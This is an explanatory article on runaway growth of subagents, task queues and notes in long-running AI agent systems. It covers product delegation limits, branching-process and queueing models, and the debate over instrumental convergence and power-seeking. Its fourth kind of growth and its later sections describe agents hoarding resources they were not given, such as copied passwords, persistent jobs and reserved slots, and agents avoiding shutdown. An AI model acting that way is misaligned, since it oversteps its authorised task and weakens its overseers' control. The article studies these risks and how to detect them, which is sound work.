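# Runaway growth of subagents and delegation structures in long-running AI agent systems

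## How agent systems create subagents, task queues and internal structure

In a system of AI agents, runaway growth is growth that causes further growth and continues without a matching increase in the assigned work. It can affect the number of agents, the list of tasks waiting for them, or the roles, notes and shared tools they build up. The concern applies to systems that run for hours or days and can start new agents without asking for approval. A big job may need many agents, so growth alone is weak evidence of a problem. Useful growth is hard to distinguish from waste, and both are hard to distinguish from growth in a system that gathers resources because they would help with almost any goal.

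### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop, whereas a chatbot replies to a message and then does nothing until the person writes again. In each cycle of the loop, the model writes a request, such as to search a folder or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next request. The loop ends when the model reports that the job is finished or a budget runs out. The software around the model is called the scaffold, though many programmers call it the harness. It supplies the tools and memory and contains the rules for running and stopping.

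Scaffolds vary widely in how much they let the model decide. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and sorted them along 12 dimensions. In Aider, the model has no tools, and the user picks the files. In Agentless, the scaffold runs a ten-stage pipeline and calls the model at fixed points. In nine of the 13, the model chooses its own tools and directs its own exploration, and the amount of work done depends heavily on its decisions.

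Everything an agent reads and writes accumulates in its context window, the text the model can take into account at once. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Subagents*, puts the usual maximum at around 1,000,000 tokens (fragments of words) and notes that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. A long job fills the window. The simplest agent in Rombaut's sample crashes when it overflows, while most of the others cut or summarize old material. An agent can also save space by delegating part of the work to a subagent, a second agent that it starts with a separate context window.

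### One delegation, step by step

Willison describes a small case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was asked to change how a website displays edits to a text, so that individual changed characters get a darker red or green. The main agent first had to find the relevant code.

The model began by writing a brief for another copy of itself; Willison wrote none of it. In the brief, the model asked for the page templates that show the comparison, the Python code that generates it, any related JavaScript, and the styles for the colored backgrounds. It also listed folders to search and keywords to try.

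The scaffold then started a subagent with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's documentation, a new subagent normally receives its own standing instructions, the brief, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code's state. The Explore subagent, which Claude Code used here, skips the last two to save time. New subagents don't receive the conversation so far or the files that the main agent has already read, so they may lack any details left out of the brief. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.

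The subagent searched for a few seconds in its own loop, reported the file and line numbers of the function that produces the comparison, and ended its run. The main agent added the report to its own context and had enough information to start editing. The search history, including the dead ends, stayed in the subagent's context.

Claude Code keeps subagent transcripts for 30 days by default, and the main agent can wake many of its finished subagents and give them more work. It can also run several subagents at once and merge their reports, though Anthropic warns that many detailed reports can fill up the context that delegation was meant to save.

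### Who decides to delegate

Five of Rombaut's 13 agents can start subagents explicitly, each in a different way. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, leaves the most to the model. The model decides when to use five tools, which start a subagent, send it further input, resume it, wait for it and close it. The scaffold limits depth by switching these tools off at the maximum depth, so an agent there cannot start another.

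OpenCode's scaffold defines four specialist agents (build, plan, explore and general) and sets the permissions of each, and the model only chooses among them. Gemini CLI gives each subagent a turn limit and a deadline, plus one last turn to return a result when time runs out. OpenHands records every delegation in the same event log as all other actions, which makes it easy to reconstruct later which agent started which. Prometheus nests its stages at least four levels deep, but its programmers laid out that nesting in advance.

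A wider survey suggests that deep nesting is rarer than it looks. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, classified 70 agent projects from a list finalized in March 2026. Of these, 21 had no subagents, 13 had one coordinator directing specialized workers, and nine allowed several levels of delegation. Several projects that seemed to permit deep recursion limited it in their source code, so anyone judging the risk of runaway growth from project descriptions would tend to overestimate it.

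The big commercial products have since loosened some of these limits. The table lists the defaults from OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Subagents*, its developer guide *Multi-agent*, and Anthropic's documentation.

| System | Levels below the main agent | Subagents active at once | Total over a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 | no limit listed |
| OpenAI's interface for developers, July 2026 | no fixed limit | 3 | no fixed limit |
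| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 | no limit |

By September 2026, OpenAI's list of Codex settings no longer included a depth limit. None of the limits in the table caps the size of the whole tree. If each agent in Claude Code started four subagents, down to the third level, there would be 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 subagents, and the depth limit doesn't stop an agent from starting more than four. A cap on simultaneous subagents slows growth, but a new one can start whenever an old one finishes.

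The trigger for delegation has also changed. OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on March 16, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*), and according to the June documentation, Codex started them only when explicitly asked. By September, most settings still required a request or a standing project instruction, but a setting named Ultra let ChatGPT delegate unprompted where parallel work would help. Claude Code matches tasks to the descriptions of its available subagents and delegates without a request. Developers who use OpenAI's models can encourage or discourage delegation with one sentence of instruction, and the guide gives a sample of each.

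### Tasks that create tasks

An agent can also create new tasks instead of new subagents. A task queue is a list of pending work that agents take tasks from and may add to. BabyAGI, a short program that circulated widely in 2023, repeatedly took a task from such a list, had a model carry it out, and then had the model write new tasks based on the result.

Claude Code has a more orderly version, described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. The feature is experimental and off by default. One session, the team lead, acts as a coordinator, meaning an agent that mainly assigns, checks or merges the work of others. The lead puts tasks on a shared list, where each is marked pending, in progress or completed. A task that depends on another stays locked until the other is completed. When a teammate finishes a task, it claims the next available one. Teammates with the task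 tools can also create tasks, so the list can grow while they work. A developer can install a check that runs whenever a task is created and can block it.

With a task queue, the number of agents may stay constant while the amount of pending work grows, so a monitor that counts only agents would not detect the growth.

### Reading a delegation tree

A delegation tree records which agents started or assigned work to which others. In a small example from OpenAI's guide, the main agent, named root, starts a researcher and a reviewer, and the reviewer starts a tester.

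Fan-out is the number of subagents that one agent starts. Here it is two for root, one for the reviewer and zero for the researcher and the tester. Depth is the number of levels below the first agent, so this tree has a depth of two. The administrative ratio is the number of coordinators divided by the number of agents that do the work itself. Root is a coordinator, and the researcher and the tester are workers, but the reviewer could be either. If it mostly reads code and only hands off the tests, it is a worker and the ratio is 1/3. If it mostly checks and merges what the tester sends, it is a coordinator and the ratio is 2/2, or 1. The name "reviewer" fits both cases, so classifying it requires reading what the agent did.

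### What else builds up

Besides subagents and tasks, agents leave behind other things, such as roles. In Claude Code, a role is a text file with a name, a description and standing instructions. Claude can write the file on request, and a role saved at user level is available in every project on the machine. The descriptions take up context in each session. If they total more than 15,000 tokens, Claude Code warns the user but still loads every role. Willison cautions against splitting work among dozens of specialists, because the main agent can usually review or debug its own output if it has enough tokens left.

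Notes are probably the most common form of internal structure. A Claude Code subagent can have a folder that persists between conversations, and each new run starts by loading up to 200 lines of the folder's main file. InfoQ (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an experimental feature in Codex for keeping notes from one context window to the next. In the version of Codex CLI that Rombaut examined, a background process extracted memories from past sessions, ranked them by use and pruned the stale ones.

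Agent teams add a registry of members and a mailbox file for each agent, which teammates use to message each other directly. Teammates also have tools to create and delete scheduled jobs. Claude Code deletes the team's registry when the session ends but keeps the task list on disk so that a resumed session can pick it up, and a subagent's memory folder carries over into later conversations. If nothing removes these leftovers, they can become a ratchet, meaning structure that grows when work increases but does not shrink as much when work decreases.

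### Four kinds of growth

Growth that follows the task is the easiest to recognize. Codex has an experimental tool that reads a spreadsheet and starts one worker for each row, where each worker might review one software component. A spreadsheet with 300 rows produces 300 workers over the course of the job, and the tool starts no more after the last row.

Other growth comes from the need to coordinate agents. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that agents editing the same code at once can create conflicts, which must then be resolved. An agent team therefore needs a lead, a task list and mailboxes that a single agent would not need. The number of pairs that might exchange messages also grows faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five agents to 45 among ten. This growth can outpace the task and still be legitimate, though past some point the extra agents create more coordination work than useful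 work.

Subagents can keep multiplying even when no new work arrives. The June documentation for Codex warned that raising the depth limit can turn broad instructions to delegate into "repeated fan-out". If the main agent is told to use subagents wherever they might help and copies that instruction into its briefs, each subagent has the same reason to delegate as its parent, and so do the subagents it starts. Whether the process dies out depends largely on the reproduction number, which is the average number of new agents that each agent creates. Mathematical models give a threshold for this number.

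The fourth kind is growth that gathers resources for later use. For example, an agent asked to fix a single bug might also copy an unrelated password into its notes and schedule a nightly job to keep a rented server running, though the fix needs neither. Gathering resources beyond the needs of the task is instrumental resource acquisition, and there is a general argument for expecting it from capable agents. But saving things for later is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic advises users to ask subagents to record what they learned, and those notes are a resource too. Resources beyond what the task needed or the user asked for would be evidence of instrumental acquisition.

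These four kinds of growth can produce the same number of agents. Twelve subagents could be twelve workers on twelve rows, or eight workers and four coordinators. They could come from a careless instruction that passed down two levels, with three agents each starting three more (3 + 9). Or one could be working while eleven sit idle in case they prove useful later. Caps make the four kinds even harder to tell apart, since under a limit of 20 they can all level off at 20. A rise between two versions of a product may reflect a changed default rather than a change in the model. For instance, Anthropic notes that when agent teams are switched on, teams can form even if the user didn't ask for one.

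The count also leaves out the queue, the notes, the scheduled jobs, and any finished subagent that resumes work under its old identity. Telling the four apart takes the delegation tree, a record of incoming work, and some idea of what each agent was doing. It also helps to keep watching after the work runs out, because the twelve workers on twelve rows will end by themselves, while a reserve kept for later will still be there.

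## Mathematical models of when delegation grows without limit

The mathematics behind the reproduction number is the branching process, which mathematicians developed long before AI agents to work out when family names die out. *The Critical Domain Size of Stochastic Population Models* (2016) lists later uses in nuclear chain reactions, population biology and the survival of mutant genes. A branching process leaves out the number of workers, which queueing theory includes, and the passage of time, which a 2008 model of office staff includes.

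### Branching processes

In the Galton–Watson process, the standard branching process, each individual has a random number of offspring, drawn independently from the same distribution. Here, the individuals are agents and their offspring are the subagents they start. The average number of offspring per individual, m, is the reproduction number.

If each agent starts m others on average, the expected size of the whole tree is 1 + m + m² + …, with one term for each generation. This sum equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1, which gives 5 agents at m = 0.8, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Near m = 1, a small change in how readily agents delegate therefore has a large effect on the number of agents and what they cost to run.

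Individual trees vary widely around these averages. Suppose an agent starts two others with probability 0.4 and none otherwise, so that m = 0.8. Six in ten trees consist of the first agent alone, while about one in ten has 13 or more agents. The mean size is 5, and the standard deviation is about 11. A single large tree is therefore poor evidence that a system has crossed the threshold.

The threshold is m = 1. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012) gives the classical theorem that the process is certain to die out if m is 1 or less and has some chance of surviving forever if m is above 1. There is one exception at exactly 1, which matters for agents. At m = 1 the expected tree size is infinite even though every tree ends, because rare enormous trees dominate the average.

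Above 1, a tree may go on forever, but it doesn't have to. Take an agent that starts two others with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, so that m = 1.2. Let q be the probability that its tree eventually ends. The tree ends if the first agent starts nobody, which has probability 0.4. It also ends if the agent starts two others and both of their subtrees end, which has probability 0.6 × q². So

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

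The solutions are 2/3 and 1. The smaller one is the extinction probability, as *Finite-size scaling of survival probability in branching processes* (2014) explains for the general case, so the tree survives with probability 1/3.

Forty percent of all trees stop at the first agent, and these make up most of the trees that end. The trees that end have 5 agents on average, the same as when m = 0.8. An engineer who studied only finished runs could therefore mistake this system for a safely limited one, even though a third of its runs would continue until something outside the tree stopped them.

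### What a depth limit changes

With a depth limit of 5, the sum stops after the fifth level below the first agent. For m = 1.2, the expected total is 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73 + 2.07 + 2.49, or about 9.9 agents, whereas without the limit it would be infinite. The table gives the expected tree size, including the first agent, for other values of m.

| Average number started, m | Depth limit 3 | Depth limit 5 | Depth limit 10 | No limit |
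|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 32 | infinite |
| 2 | 15 | 63 | 2,047 | infinite |

A depth limit has little effect when each agent creates an average of 0.8 subagents, because most delegation trees end before they reach it. If the average is 2, the total number of agents depends almost entirely on the limit, since each extra level roughly doubles the total. A depth limit therefore works well as long as agents delegate only slightly too much.

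A depth limit also blurs the threshold. *Exact derivation of a finite-size-scaling law and corrections to scaling* (2016) studies this effect for processes with a limited number of generations. In the two-or-none example, the chance that a tree reaches the fifth level rises from about 10% at m = 0.8 to 22% at m = 1 and 40% at m = 1.2, with no jump at m = 1. In a product limited to five levels, a slightly subcritical system (m below 1) would look much like a slightly supercritical one (m above 1) until someone raised the limit.

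Developers of agent products have been adjusting these limits through 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) first let Claude Code's subagents start their own subagents, and capped the nesting at five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". In August, Anthropic (2026) removed a separate cap of 200 subagents per session so that long sessions could keep starting new ones. By late November, the default depth limit was three levels. If each agent starts four others, reducing the limit from five levels to three cuts a full tree from 1,364 subagents to 84, so the lower depth limit provides much of the protection that the session cap did.

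The open-source agent OpenClaw has looser defaults. It allows delegation down to depth 5, with up to five active children per agent and eight subagents running at once. A full tree would hold 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents. The total can exceed this because the limit of five covers only active children.

### The endless chain

The exception at m = 1 occurs when every individual has exactly one offspring. Nobody ever has zero, so the line can't die out. Mathematicians usually set this case aside. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) excludes it as trivial, and *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits* (2015) mentions it only in a parenthesis.

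Endless delegation is a practical fault in agent systems. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes an agent that hands its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt. Each subagent does the same, so no agent ever does any work. The chain grows linearly, by one agent per level, so a monitor that looks for high fan-out would miss it.

Lossless Context Management (LCM) handles memory and delegation for a coding agent called Volt. It limits delegation by requiring subagents to keep some of the work. When a subagent asks to start another subagent, it must fill in two extra fields describing the work it is handing over and the work it will still do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the job directly. The first agent is exempt because it has no parent and the check still applies to the subagents it starts. Read-only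 exploration agents are also exempt because they can't start subagents.

The rule ends chains because each handover must be smaller than the one before. If a task consists of 12 separate pieces and each agent keeps at least one, the chain can have at most 12 agents. Ehrlich and Blackman conclude that Volt needs no depth limit, which holds if the work comes in pieces of some minimum size and agents keep what they declare. If each agent kept 1% of what it received, the chain would satisfy the rule but take 459 handovers to bring the remaining work below 1% of the original. An agent might also keep only "a final check of the result" and pass down nearly the whole job.

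Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation when they evaluated Volt on OOLONG, a benchmark of classifying and counting items in long texts. But Volt handles much of that work through separate model calls that can't delegate, so runaway delegation had few chances to occur. Their result is therefore weak support for dropping the depth limit.

A depth limit also stops delegation chains, and it adds little overhead. With a limit of 5, five agents pass the task along and the sixth has to do it.

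Neither measure limits width much. The retained-work rule doesn't apply when an agent splits its work into parallel tasks, on the grounds that siblings don't form a chain. Volt also has a tool that starts one subagent for each item in a list, and those subagents can use the same tool on lists of their own. Ehrlich and Blackman give the example of a job that covers several code repositories and every file in each. With 50 repositories of 200 files each, the job would start 50 + 10,000 = 10,050 subagents. Each level works on something strictly smaller than the last, as the termination argument requires, and the tree ends when the files run out.

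Extending the rule to parallel tasks would make little difference, because it limits the length of each delegation chain but not the number of chains. If every agent had to keep one file and could delegate the rest, 10,000 files could still lead to 10,000 agents. If one agent could have handled 100 short files by itself, the tree would be a hundred times larger than the work required.

### Queues whose tasks create tasks

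Some systems keep the number of agents fixed and let the task list grow instead, as BabyAGI did. Growth then depends on a, the average number of further tasks that each task adds to the queue. If 10 tasks an hour arrive from outside, they add 10a tasks, which add 10a² more, and so on. When a is below 1, the agents face a total of 10/(1 − a) tasks an hour, which is 25 if a is 0.6 and 100 if a is 0.9.

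The formula is the one for the expected size of a tree, with a in place of m. What's new is that the workers can do only so much. With c workers that each finish s tasks an hour, the queue is stable (meaning that the backlog doesn't grow without limit) if

A/(1 − a) < c × s

where A is the number of tasks arriving from outside each hour.

For example, five workers that each finish six tasks an hour can handle 30 in total, which is enough for the 25 tasks an hour that result when a = 0.6. They fall behind once a exceeds 1 − 10/30, or two thirds, so the backlog starts to grow without limit well before each task creates an average of one new task.

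Suppose a is 0.7 and the workers are always busy. They finish 30 tasks an hour, and those tasks add 21 new ones to the queue. Another 10 arrive from outside, for a total of 31, so the backlog grows by one task an hour. At a = 0.9, it grows by seven an hour.

Both backlogs would clear if the outside work stopped. At a = 0.7, the workers would finish 30 tasks an hour and add only 21, so the list would shrink by nine an hour. At a = 1.1, they would add 33, and the list would keep growing even without outside work. Only this last case is runaway growth in the strict sense. The other two are overload, which more workers can fix. When a is above 1, more workers make the list grow faster, because they add more tasks than they finish.

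Even a stable queue can be slow. In the simplest random queue, with one worker, an average of 4 tasks are waiting or in progress when the worker is busy 80% of the time, and 19 when it is busy 95% of the time. A long backlog may therefore mean only that the system is running close to capacity.

Agents share another queue at the servers that run the language model. A server has to keep intermediate results in memory for every text it is processing, and *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that once the expected workload exceeds this memory, no scheduling algorithm can stop delays from growing without bound. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (2026) gives the matching condition for keeping delays bounded, which is that requests must arrive more slowly than the server can process them, by at least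 a small margin. It measures a request's load as the memory the request occupies, added up over its lifetime, so an agent with a long context adds more load than one with a short context.

An operator with a good estimate of the arrival rate can use that condition to decide how many processors to buy. The rate is harder to estimate with agents, because a reply from the server often leads to further requests. The operator needs the total rate including these, A/(1 − *a*), where A is the rate of initial requests and *a* is the average number of further requests that each request causes. An error in *a* matters most when *a* is close to 1. If the operator planned for 0.8 and the actual value was 0.9, the load would be twice what was planned.

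### Parkinson's law as a growth factor

A branching process measures growth in generations rather than time, so a tree with m = 1.2 might double in minutes or in months. The model also has no separate rate at which agents leave, though a system that quickly closes finished agents should stay smaller than one that doesn't.

*Parkinson's Law Quantified* (Klimek, Hanel and Thurner, 2008) presents a model that includes both. It builds on the essays of C. N. Parkinson, who had noticed in British naval and colonial staffing records that administrations grew even as their work shrank. He attributed this to officials wanting subordinates and not rivals. The model turns his explanation into a rule that a promoted official also gets r new subordinates.

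Let N be the number of subordinate staff. Three things happen in one time step:

- A share γ of them leave.
- A share p win promotion and stop being subordinates.
- Each promotion brings in r newcomers, which adds r × p × N.

The number at the next step is therefore

N × (1 − γ − p) + r × p × N = N × [1 − γ + (r − 1)p]

The r − 1 is there because each promotion adds r subordinates and takes one away. Retirement comes in as a separate factor. If a share q of the subordinates reach the age limit in a given step, they leave before they can win promotion, and the growth factor becomes

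λ = [1 − γ + (r − 1)p] × (1 − q)

The staff grows if λ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. (Klimek and colleagues also write the staff as proportional to e^λt, which would put the threshold at 0. Their equations and their diagram of growing and shrinking bureaucracies both use 1, so λ is a factor per step.)

Without retirement, the staff grows only if (r − 1)p exceeds γ, so faster exits can offset a good deal of hiring. With three subordinates per promotion, a 2% chance of promotion per step and a 1% exit rate, λ is 1 − 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 1.03, and the staff doubles in about 23 steps. If the exit rate is 5% and the other values stay the same, λ is 0.99 and the staff halves in about 69 steps.

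In an agent system, the four quantities might correspond to the following.

| Quantity | In a bureaucracy | In an agent system |
|---|---|---|
| r | subordinates gained per promotion | subagents started when a worker becomes a coordinator |
| p | chance of promotion per step | chance per step that a worker starts delegating |
| γ | chance of quitting per step | chance per step that an agent finishes, fails or gets shut down |
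| Retirement | fixed length of service | time or turn limit on each run |

The reproduction number is above 1 exactly when this λ is. Without retirement, a subordinate is eventually promoted or leaves, and the chance of promotion is p/(p + γ). With a 1% exit rate, two thirds of subordinates are promoted and bring in three others each, so the reproduction number is 2. With a 5% exit rate, only 2/7 are promoted, and the reproduction number is 0.86.

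Retirement lowers both the growth factor and the reproduction number. In the case with λ = 1.03, retirement after 40 steps lowers the factor only to about 1.023, because a growing staff is mostly young and few members are near the limit. Retirement after 22 steps or fewer brings it below 1. For agents, this suggests that a short enough time limit can stop growth. If one step is a minute, OpenClaw's sample settings give each run 900 seconds, or 15 steps, which would lower the reproduction number from 2 to about 0.73. But a time limit also cuts off long jobs that were going well.

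Without retirement, the model's administrative ratio, the ratio of promoted to subordinate staff, settles at 1/(r − 1). For r = 3, that is one coordinator for every two workers. The ratio is the same whether the exit rate is 1%, at which the staff doubles every 23 steps, or 5%, at which it shrinks, so a stable ratio does not show that growth has stopped.

The model describes agents only roughly. Its officials get subordinates once, at promotion, whereas a coordinating agent can start more subagents at any time. Exits are permanent in the model, but a finished subagent can often resume. Klimek and colleagues derived the threshold from the equations without fitting p and r to staffing records, so their result shows that Parkinson's mechanism is enough to produce exponential growth, but not how often it operates. The formula does not include the amount of work, so it illustrates growth unrelated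 to the task but is a poor guide to any system where agents delegate because there is a lot to do.

### Where the assumptions fail

Constant rates are probably the least realistic assumption. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a study of agents that can start new copies of themselves, the language model decides when to delegate, what to hand over and whether to run the copies in parallel. There is no reason to expect the average number of copies per agent to be the same at every level. Suppose an agent halves a job of 64 units and passes the halves on, and its subagents keep halving until each has a single unit. Every agent in the first six levels starts two others, so m appears to be 2, and a branching process with that rate would probably never end. This tree stops at 127 agents because the work can't be divided any further. Ehrlich and Blackman suggest that Volt's list-processing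 tool avoids infinite recursion for the same reason.

The rate could also rise with depth, for instance if vague briefs lead to failures and agents respond to failures by starting helpers. Crossing the threshold depends on m staying above 1 as the tree gets deeper, and a high value in the first two levels is weak evidence that it will.

Agents are also not independent. They usually run on the same model with the same instructions, so whatever makes one delegate too much is likely to affect the others. Suppose m is 0.5 in half of a system's runs and 1.3 in the other half, perhaps because some projects contain an instruction to use subagents freely. Half of the runs are then above the threshold, and without a limit the expected tree size is infinite, even though the average m of 0.9 would suggest trees of 10 agents. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026), a mathematical study of agent trees,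 makes the related point that shared models and tools can cause failures in several branches at once. Wang recommends treating the branching model as a diagnostic and not as a literal description of deployed agents.

A model needs a separate rate for each kind of agent. Suppose each coordinator starts four workers, and one worker in five starts another coordinator. Each coordinator then leads to an average of 0.8 further coordinators, and the whole tree has an expected 5 coordinators and 20 workers. If three workers in ten started a coordinator, the average would be 1.2 and the tree might never end. The threshold is one worker in four. A monitor that measured only how many workers each coordinator starts would read four in every case. Growth in agents and growth in agents holding permissions likewise have separate reproduction numbers, so one can be above 1 while the other is below it.

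A shared budget also breaks the assumptions, but in a way that limits growth. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) extended Claude Code's optional spending cap to subagents. Once spending reaches the cap, Claude can't start new subagents, and those running in the background stop. If each agent costs at least 50 cents, a $50 budget allows at most about 100 of them, whether m is 0.9 or 3. Wang argues for separate limits on computation because a tree that can do no outside harm may still consume resources without end. However, a spending cap doesn't change how readily agents delegate, and it stops useful branches as well as useless ones.

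A limit on simultaneous agents makes m depend on how many are already running, which is a case of density dependence. When 20 subagents are running in Claude Code, the next launch normally fails, and Claude gets an error message with an instruction not to retry. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't check the limit when a finished subagent is resumed, and sessions in a mode called ultracode are exempt. Where the limit holds, the total number of subagents launched grows linearly instead of exponentially. If each subagent takes ten minutes and another always replaces it, Claude Code can run 120 subagents an hour, or 2,880 a day, with never more than 20 running at once.

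## The argument that capable agents gather resources

A branching process describes the size of a delegation tree but doesn't explain why an agent would start another. One possible reason is that extra agents, computing time and permissions would help with whatever the system is doing. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. His standard example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

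Applied to a system that runs for days and can start subagents, the argument has four premises:

1. More resources help with most goals.
2. The system plans over its own resources, meaning that it considers how its actions affect what it will have later.
3. Subagents and computing time count as resources.
4. Nothing in the system's goal or training makes resources costly enough to stop it from gathering them.

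### More resources help with most goals

This idea is usually called instrumental convergence, a name that comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These include resources, self-preservation and better technology.

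Critics dispute the step from resources being useful to agents pursuing them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that resources would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue them, and that many would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad mainly disputes the third, which arguments for an AI catastrophe need. Subagent growth can be a problem even if that claim is false, because an agent that starts fifty unneeded subagents wastes money without endangering anyone.

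Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any rise in the chance of achieving a goal counts as promoting it, however small the rise, a great many things promote almost any goal, and the premise is true but not very informative.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the thesis. It uses a Markov decision process, which is a set of states with actions that move an agent between them, and a reward function that gives each state a number. In the main example, the agent starts at a junction and can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. The left room has one state in which the agent can stay forever and the right room has two, so there are four such states including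 shutdown.

For any assignment of rewards to states, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least half of the possible ways to shuffle those rewards. Whenever shutdown gives the best long-run average, swapping its reward with that of a place to stay in one of the rooms makes staying there best instead. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the fraction to at least three quarters, as one would expect when shutdown is only one of the four places to stay.

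Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The discount rate γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before, and the average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state in the right room where the agent can stay has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two states and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

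Turner and colleagues prove two general results from this. If the options at one state include a relabeled copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most shuffles of the rewards. Under some further conditions, the action that keeps more options open is more often optimal. Both results are about optimal behavior in environments with finitely many states. Neither shows that an agent will accumulate resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that this happens, for agents that value the distant future almost as much as the present. Thorstad criticizes this gap, arguing that an agent could avoid shutdown without taking anything from anyone.

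Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by shuffling its rewards. Swapping the values of someone who values helping an old woman across the street and abhors robbing her would give that person the opposite values, but this doesn't show that the person could easily have become a robber. Training, like upbringing, makes some values much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

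In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The second seems more likely to me, and it also weakens the argument that agents will avoid shutdown.

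Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligence with desires chosen at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. In a series of choices, he finds a bias toward actions that leave more choices open later, much as Turner and colleagues do, but no general bias toward survival or resources. For example, suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Random desires usually favor playing, because more of the possible plans begin that way. Gallow also finds a bias toward actions that leave less to chance, which might count against starting subagents with unpredictable results. None of his examples of sequential choice involve gathering something now and spending it later, so they are weak evidence against a bias toward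 doing that.

Much of this dispute about random goals is irrelevant to an agent with a known job. If the job is to find as many bugs as possible, more computing time helps, and we can tell that without counting reward functions.

### The system plans over its own resources

Omohundro's case for this premise rests on the waste that inconsistent preferences can cause. In a talk on his paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better. Omohundro argues that a system able to improve itself would remove flaws like this and come to behave like a rational economic agent, which weighs the future consequences of everything it does.

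Current agents may be far from perfect planners. A language model may start a subagent simply because its instructions suggest it, without estimating what resources the system will have an hour later. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) assume a perfect planner in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and they concede that their model may have little bearing on what limited algorithms find. But agents may accumulate subagents even without explicit planning. If runs with more subagents scored better in training, a model could learn to start them without reasoning about why.

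A short horizon also removes much of the incentive, because resources gathered now are useful only later. In the junction example, an agent with a discount rate of zero considers only the next state. If the rewards of all states are independent draws from the same distribution, going left and going right are equally likely to be optimal, even though the right room has more options. Similarly, if a shared tool takes 30 minutes to set up and saves five minutes an hour, it takes six hours to recover the setup time. An agent with a one-hour limit has no reason to build it, but one that runs for three days does. The short-horizon objection is therefore weakest for the long-running systems in which runaway growth is the main concern.

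### Subagents and computing time count as resources

Computing time is more clearly a resource than subagents are, because more of it would let a system run faster and for longer, as Bostrom notes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define resources broadly, as anything that can widen the set of actions available to an agent, so a subagent counts because it lets the system read one file while editing another. Their model represents computing time only crudely, for instance by letting an agent act more often once it holds certain resources.

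But subagents also use up resources. Each one uses tokens, and its report takes up room in the main agent's context. An agent that can start a new subagent within seconds has little reason to keep a reserve of them. A reserve makes more sense when something is scarce. If only 20 subagents can run at once, an agent that holds 15 of the places can be sure of having them later. Similarly, a subagent that has spent an hour reading a codebase takes an hour to replace. An agent that gathered resources for later would therefore have more reason to hold on to budget, credentials, places under a cap and context that took a long time to build than to maximize its number of subagents. A low number of subagents is thus weak evidence that an agent isn't acquiring resources.

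### Nothing makes resources costly enough

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show most precisely what this premise requires. They divide the world into regions and give the agent a score for the final state of each. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total score, and resources from one region can give it more options in the others.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region. If it can gather resources there without any lasting loss, and without using resources that its best plan needs elsewhere, at least one optimal plan gathers them. This result is weak because another optimal plan may leave the region alone. If the gathered resources also allow a better outcome elsewhere than any plan could achieve without them, every optimal plan gathers them.

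Their last theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but only up to some amount Δ, the difference between its best and worst possible scores there. Every optimal plan still gathers resources from the region if

best score elsewhere using the resources > best score elsewhere without them + Δ

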